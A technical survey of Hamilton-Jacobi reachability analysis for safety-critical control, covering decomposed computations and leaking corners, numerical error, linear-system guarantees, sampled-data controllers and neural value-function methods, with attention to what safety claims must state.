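Aerial refuelling has this second kind of target. In a version that Jerry Ding and Tomlin studied in 2010, a tanker flies straight at constant speed, and a drone has to reach a small rectangular zone near it without hitting the tanker. The equations are the same as for the oblivious evader, but the drone's input is now the control, and a set that is too large may include states from which the drone cannot succeed. Mitchell considered the method unsuitable for this task, and had not yet worked out how to include the requirement to avoid the tanker.

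The results of Chen and colleagues show when separate computations give the correct reach set. For two self-contained subsystems that share a control, with no disturbance, the cases are:

| | Target is the intersection of two sets | Target is their union |
|---|---|---|
| Control tries to reach it | may leak | exact |
| Control tries to avoid it | exact | may leak |

Reaching an intersection requires one control that satisfies both conditions, while reaching a union requires a control that satisfies either. The reverse holds for avoidance, as in the earlier example of the car and the two strips. All four cases become exact if the subsystems have independent controls and no control affects the variables they share.

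A leak in the avoidance case can cause an accident. For example, suppose a boat with a top speed of 1 is near a corner where a western shore meets a southern one, and a current carries it west at 0.9 and south at 0.9. The boat can hold its position against either part of the current alone, so according to the separate computations it can stay off both shores indefinitely. But holding against both at once would take a speed of 1.27. If the boat starts 0.1 from each shore, it will run aground within about half a second whatever it does.

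### Finding and repairing the corners

One remedy is to keep the decomposed result wherever it is correct and recompute the rest. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, by He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025), proposes a way to do this. They define a leaking corner as any state where the combined value function differs from the true one. Their method for detecting leaking corners allows several control inputs with a joint limit, such as a maximum speed, whereas an earlier method worked only when the control was a single number.

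Their test compares the value functions of the two subsystems, V₁ and V₂. In the reaching problem, the combined value is the larger of the two, so it belongs to the subsystem that is harder to satisfy. Now let that subsystem have the control it wants. The other subsystem must manage with whatever is left, and its value gets worse by some amount Δ. If its value was better by at least Δ to begin with, it can afford the loss and the combined value is correct. A leak is therefore possible only where

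|V₁ − V₂| < Δ

For example, suppose the vehicle in the plane must reach the box |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 within a second. Starting from (2, 0.9), it needs its full speed along x, which leaves none for y. But y is already within range, so the separate results agree with the true one. Starting from (1.9, 1.9), it would need nearly its full speed along both axes at once, which is impossible, so the state leaks.

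The repair works backwards in time like the ordinary solver. At each step, it recomputes the flagged states with the full-dimensional equation. If a new value differs from the combined one, the algorithm also recomputes the neighbouring states and continues outward until the values agree. All other states keep the combined value, which takes less computation. Mitchell and his colleagues assume that every connected region of leaking states contains a point where V₁ and V₂ are equal, so that the test finds at least part of each region.

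They tried this on the same box problem with a 101 × 101 grid. After one step of 0.02 seconds, 200 nodes had wrong values and the test flagged 201. After ten steps, 1,344 were wrong but the test flagged only 1,001, presumably because numerical error on the grid spreads the affected region. The outward search made up for this, and after the repair no node differed from the direct solution by more than the tolerance of 0.001.

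As the simulated period grew to a fifth of a second, the speed-up fell from about 16 times to 2. For one step, the decomposition and repair together took 2 milliseconds, compared with 33 for the direct computation. For ten steps they took 165 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the repair, compared with 336. The repair code was not parallelized, though, while the direct solver was, so a better implementation might be considerably faster.

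The larger test used a six-variable planar quadrotor that had to stay out of the region where x ≤ 0 or y ≤ 0. Because this region is a union, the solution can leak in the unsafe direction. Each subsystem had four variables: one position, the matching velocity, the roll angle and its rate. After one step of 0.02 seconds, combining the subsystems gave wrong values at 3.9 million of the 86 million nodes, and the repair corrected them all. Mitchell and his colleagues then extended the period to 0.1 seconds, which took 263 seconds of computing, 251 of them for the repair. They report a comparison with the direct solution only for the single step.

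A tenth of a second is very short for a safety analysis; the tube in the two-vehicle game took 2.6 units of time to stop growing. The grid was also coarse, with 21 nodes per dimension. The repair stores the combined value at every node of the full grid, so each array takes as much memory as it does in the direct method.

He and colleagues worded their definitions to cover MIE too, but they tested the repair only on self-contained subsystems and left other methods for future work.

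## What the remaining limits allow one to claim about safety

Faster computers have raised the practical limit for grids only slightly. In 2020 Mitchell wrote that going beyond four or five dimensions required reformulating the problem, for example with projections or MIE. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit on standard hardware at six dimensions.

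Six-dimensional problems require a coarse grid and a long computation. The solver library *OptimizedDP* (2022) took about 24 hours on a six-dimensional grid with 25 points per dimension, or 244 million nodes. If one of the variables were position along a 20-metre corridor, neighbouring nodes would be more than 80 cm apart.

Graphics processors help much more when there are few variables. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved the two-vehicle game in 8.9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, with 51 nodes per dimension. Mitchell reported 20 minutes in 2008, though not necessarily for the same grid. At 8.9 milliseconds per solution, a robot can recompute its tube about 112 times a second. This is useful because a tube computed in advance is out of date as soon as the wind or the road surface changes.

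For four variables, Weekly and Bayen's solver takes 16 milliseconds with 31 nodes per dimension and 222 milliseconds with 51. The number of nodes grows about sevenfold and the time nearly fourteenfold, partly because smaller cells require smaller time steps. They call this the "4D ceiling" and recommend decomposition or learned approximations for anything larger.

### The exact solution and the computed one

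Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin's 2005 theorem applies to the exact solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, but a solver returns an approximation. Wang and colleagues note that suitable schemes converge to the exact solution as the grid spacing and the time step go to zero. Convergence does not establish how large the error is on a particular grid, or which side of the true boundary the computed one lies on. If φ at some node should be −0.01 and the solver returns 0.01, an unsafe state counts as safe.

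Weekly and Bayen's tests show that a solver's settings can change the size of the tube it computes. They compared their program with an established one on a four-variable pursuit game. At default settings, their tube was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller, because the programs differ in how they continue φ past the edge of the grid and in how much artificial smoothing they add to keep the computation stable. When they matched both settings, the tubes agreed to within 0.6%. Neither default is obviously a mistake, and a user who ran only one of the programs would have had no sign of the discrepancy.

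They describe reachability tubes as "certified", but agreement between two programs doesn't bound the error of either. They are more careful in their advice, which is to treat a thin band along the boundary as uncertain, because single-precision arithmetic, which gives the solver much of its speed, changes the label of up to 0.1% of the cells in the four-variable tube.

Mitchell (2015) makes the same distinction using the viability kernel in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations*. Given a set K in which the system must stay, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some control keeps the system in K for the whole period. If K is everything outside the target, the kernel is everything outside the reach tube. (With a disturbance, the corresponding set is the discriminating kernel.) An inner guarantee means that the computed kernel lies inside the true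 one, or equivalently that the computed tube contains the true tube.

Mitchell rates the accuracy of level set methods, which include the grid solver, as "excellent", but lists no inner guarantee for them. Some other grid algorithms have one, but need a finer grid for the same accuracy. MIE has the same problem as the full grid method if it uses the same kind of solver. Its rectangles are conservative in theory, but a computed upper bound could still be slightly too low.

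### Measuring the error against a known answer

One could enlarge the computed tube by a safety margin, but choosing the margin requires some idea of the error, and most nonlinear games have no exact solution to compare with. Mitchell's 2020 benchmark therefore provides the two-vehicle game as a public test, with code that computes points on the true boundary.

At any fixed relative heading, the boundary consists of half the collision circle and two curves that start at the ends of that half and meet at a sharp point. Each point on the curves is the start of a trajectory with a few segments, and both vehicles hold their turn rates constant during each segment. In each segment, the vehicles turn the same way, they turn opposite ways, or the pursuer flies straight, so trigonometry gives the trajectory's starting position. At the sharp point, the trajectories for the left and right curves must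 start at the same place. This gives two equations for the two durations, which the code solves numerically to nearly the computer's full precision.

A perfect solver would return φ = 0 at all these points. A positive value means the computed tube is too small there, and a negative value means it is too large. Dividing the size of the value by the steepness of φ gives roughly the distance by which the boundary is misplaced.

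It can also test methods meant for more variables, because the game has the same solution in its original six variables. One can therefore check a method in six dimensions without a six-dimensional grid. The test result applies only to this game, and a solver that does well here might do worse on a system with sharper corners or faster motion.

### Guarantees for linear systems

Mitchell's work with Shahab Kaynama, John Maidens, Meeko Oishi and Guy Dumont gives up nonlinear motion to get an inner guarantee in many dimensions. In discrete time, the algorithm starts with K₀ = K and repeats

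Kₙ₊₁ = K₀ ∩ Reach(1, Kₙ)

Here Reach(1, Kₙ) contains the states from which some control leads into Kₙ after one step. Each round keeps only the states from which the system can stay in K for one more step.

A continuous-time system might leave K and return between two steps. To prevent this, the algorithm first removes a strip along the edge of K, as wide as the greatest distance the system can travel in one step. At a top speed of 2 metres per second and a step of 0.01 seconds, the strip is 2 cm wide.

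The saving comes from storing each set as an ellipsoid, which in 12 dimensions takes only 90 numbers, 12 for its centre and 78 for its shape. However, the intersection of two ellipsoids is not usually an ellipsoid, so the algorithm replaces it with an ellipsoid that fits inside. The result still contains only safe states but loses some of them at each step, and Mitchell rates its accuracy as only "fair".

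The other version uses support vectors. For each of several directions, it finds the point of the set that lies furthest that way. If the set is convex, the solid with these points as corners lies entirely inside it. The same calculation also yields an outer approximation at no extra cost, so one can see how much the inner one might be missing. Mitchell compares the three approaches as follows, where d is the dimension, n the number of grid nodes per dimension and k the number of ellipsoids or support vectors:

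| | Level sets | Ellipsoids | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | nonlinear | linear | linear |
| Cost grows as | nᵈ | kd³ | kd² |
| Accuracy | excellent | fair | good |
| Inner guarantee | no | yes | yes |
| Handles a disturbance | yes | yes | no |

Theory shows only that the computation needed for the ellipsoid and support vector methods is polynomial in the dimension d. The exponents, 3 for ellipsoids and 2 for support vectors, are estimates from experiments. With these exponents, doubling d would multiply the computation by about eight for ellipsoids and four for support vectors, whereas on a grid it squares the number of nodes.

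Kaynama and colleagues used ellipsoids for a twelve-dimensional quadrotor model with a disturbance. The support vector method handled a twenty-dimensional model of heat flow, but it works only in discrete time and doesn't yet produce a controller. For this reason, Mitchell was working mainly on ellipsoids in 2015, even though they are less accurate.

A guarantee for a linear quadrotor model does not automatically cover a real quadrotor, whose motion is nonlinear. One remedy is to bound the difference between the model and the real motion and treat it as part of the disturbance. Mitchell reports a rigorous analysis of a nonlinear quadrotor model that relied on the method's tolerance of disturbances, but that model had only three variables.

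### Controllers that act at intervals

The continuous-time theory assumes that the controller measures the state continuously and can change its input at any instant. A digital controller measures the state at intervals and holds its input constant between measurements.

A car approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and can either coast or brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so the continuous-time solution lets it coast until it is 10 metres away. If the controller checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, the car could be 10.5 metres from the wall at one check and is allowed to coast. By the next check it is 9.5 metres away and can no longer avoid a crash.

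Mitchell, Chen and Oishi (2012), in *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability (Extended Version)*, build this delay into the computation. For each input in a finite list, they compute the states from which holding that input for a full interval leads into the target. A state is unsafe for one interval if it belongs to all these sets. The set of unsafe states becomes the target for the next round, and the computation continues backward in time.

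They then find the states outside the final unsafe set from which some input could drive the system into it before the next check. In the car example, at 10 metres per second, these are the distances between 10 and 11 metres. At these distances the controller must already use only safe inputs, while further away it can use any input.

Mitchell and colleagues prove that, for a controller of this kind, the computed tube contains the true one and may be strictly larger. The method counts a state as unsafe if every input takes it into the earlier unsafe set at some point during an interval. But the states in that set are unsafe at the moment of a check, and a vehicle that passes through one between checks may still escape because it has less time left before it can change direction.

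In their example, a vehicle moves steadily downwards, chooses left or right once per unit of time, and must pass through a gap between two triangular obstacles. The true unsafe set is a lattice of separate diamonds, but the computed set eventually covers almost the whole region above the obstacles. The computed set is safe but far too pessimistic, and the proof still doesn't account for numerical error from the level set methods they use to solve the equations.

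### Neural value functions

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. As Wang and colleagues explain, training needs no examples of correct answers. The program picks states and times at random, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts it to reduce the error. Training starts near the final time, where the value is known, and gradually extends to earlier times. Memory use no longer depends on the number of grid nodes, so it becomes possible to analyze systems with ten or more variables.

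Training penalizes a mismatch equally in both directions, but for safety the learned value should never be higher than the true one. With τ as the length of the period, it is enough that the learned φ equals φ₀ at τ = 0 and that

φ ≤ φ₀ and ∂φ/∂τ − H(x, p) ≤ 0

hold at every state and time. A standard result called the comparison principle then puts φ at or below the true value function everywhere, so the learned tube contains the true one.

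In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train a network with the aim of meeting these conditions. They set φ to φ₀ minus τ times the network's positive output, so the first inequality always holds. For the second, they penalize any state where the left side is above −ε, a small safety margin. A further penalty keeps φ from falling lower than necessary. When they left out both this penalty and a related one, the network labelled every state unsafe, which satisfies the inequalities but is useless.

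The exact solution of the equation with the margin provably gives a tube that contains the true tube, and its value is at most ετ too low. But the theorem is about an exact solution, which training only approximates. On a quadrotor with 13 variables, DeepReach violated at least one of the inequalities at 49% of sampled points, compared with 3% for the new method.

They also used the learned functions as safety filters, which override an ordinary controller when φ reaches zero. The quadrotor hit the obstacle in 8.5% of runs without a filter, 8.1% with DeepReach, and 5.2% with the new method. There was no adversary in this test. Some runs may have started in states where a collision was unavoidable, but no one can check this because no one can compute the true tube in 13 dimensions.

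The six-variable version of the two-vehicle game allows a stricter test, since the three-variable solution shows which starting states are safe. From safe starts, against an adversary controlled by another network, the evader collided in 7.8% of runs with the new filter, 9.8% with DeepReach and 16% with no filter. Yet the new method classified unsafe states as safe at a rate of only 0.06%. The filter also steers using the slopes of φ, which can presumably be wrong even where the sign of φ is right.

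### What sampling can and cannot show

If the second inequality fails by at most δ everywhere, the true tube is still contained when every state with φ ≤ δT is counted as unsafe, where T is the full period. Givens and colleagues estimate δ from 200,000 random points. Their estimate holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the sampled range of states and times. This does not guarantee containment, because the comparison principle requires the bound everywhere and the violations in the remaining 1% could be much larger.

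One percent of the state space may also be a larger region than it sounds, because in 13 dimensions a box that spans 70% of the range of every variable fills only about 1% of the space.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, tested a learning method on a system with 80 state variables, a network in which one member can't be controlled and the other 79 can. The system's equations split into smaller parts, so the correct answer is known. The method wrongly classed states as successful at a rate of about 2.1%, much the same as an improved version of DeepReach. This is good evidence that a neural network can represent a value function in 80 dimensions, but weaker evidence about systems whose equations can't be split this way, for which a learning method would be most useful.

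The same work reports inputs with more than 16,000 dimensions. These are mostly the pixels of a 128 × 128 overhead image that a racing car's safety filter receives. The car's motion depends on far fewer quantities, so the figure is not a count of state variables in the sense used for a grid.

In 50 simulated trials, the filtered car never crashed, while the unfiltered one crashed in about half. On a real track, a small car completed 10 laps without a collision at up to 1.5 metres per second. These results are impressive for a filter that took about an hour to train, but zero crashes in 50 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of nearly 6%.

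Feng and colleagues also verify 3.65% of the state space as safe for a 13-variable quadrotor that must fly through a gate, whereas the competing methods verify none. (From most random starting states, no control can prevent a violation.) "Verified" here means that, with very high confidence, at most 1% of the states in the region lead to a violation. They acknowledge that their method does not converge to the exact optimum, because it considers only extreme inputs such as full left or full right.

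A formal verifier can replace the sample with a proof. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) use random search to find a network's mistakes during training, then pass the finished network to a program that checks the safety conditions over the entire state space. This check is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

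The proof covers one fixed backup controller, so it may leave out states from which a better controller could keep the car safe. It represents the car's motion under that controller with a second neural network, so the guarantee holds for the car only if the network reproduces that motion exactly throughout the certified region. Clement and colleagues state this as an assumption. Their conditions apply at discrete time steps, so they do not by themselves rule out a collision between steps.

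### What a claim of provable safety must state

A claim that a system is "provably safe" is therefore incomplete without its conditions. For the two-vehicle game, these include that both vehicles move exactly as the equations describe, at a constant speed of 5, and that the disturbance, the pursuer's turn rate, stays between −1 and 1. The claim does not cover a pursuer that can turn at 1.1.

A safety claim must also specify the time horizon and how often the evader can steer. The tube for this game stops growing at about 2.6 units of time, so a result computed that far holds indefinitely, but one computed only to 1 does not rule out a collision at 1.5. Two vehicles flying at each other close the gap by a full unit in 0.1 units of time, so an evader that steers only at such intervals needs the sampled-data version of the tube.

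A safety claim must also make the direction of approximation explicit, and the computed unsafe set must contain the true one. When Mitchell and Tomlin proposed the projection method, this containment was still a conjecture for projections in general. A result assembled from subsystems also needs an argument that leaking corners do not cause the computed set to omit unsafe states.

The largest numerical error that Mitchell and colleagues measured in this game was about one grid cell, so the evader should start evading at least one cell early. This margin is based on measurements rather than a proof, and most systems have no exact solution to measure against.
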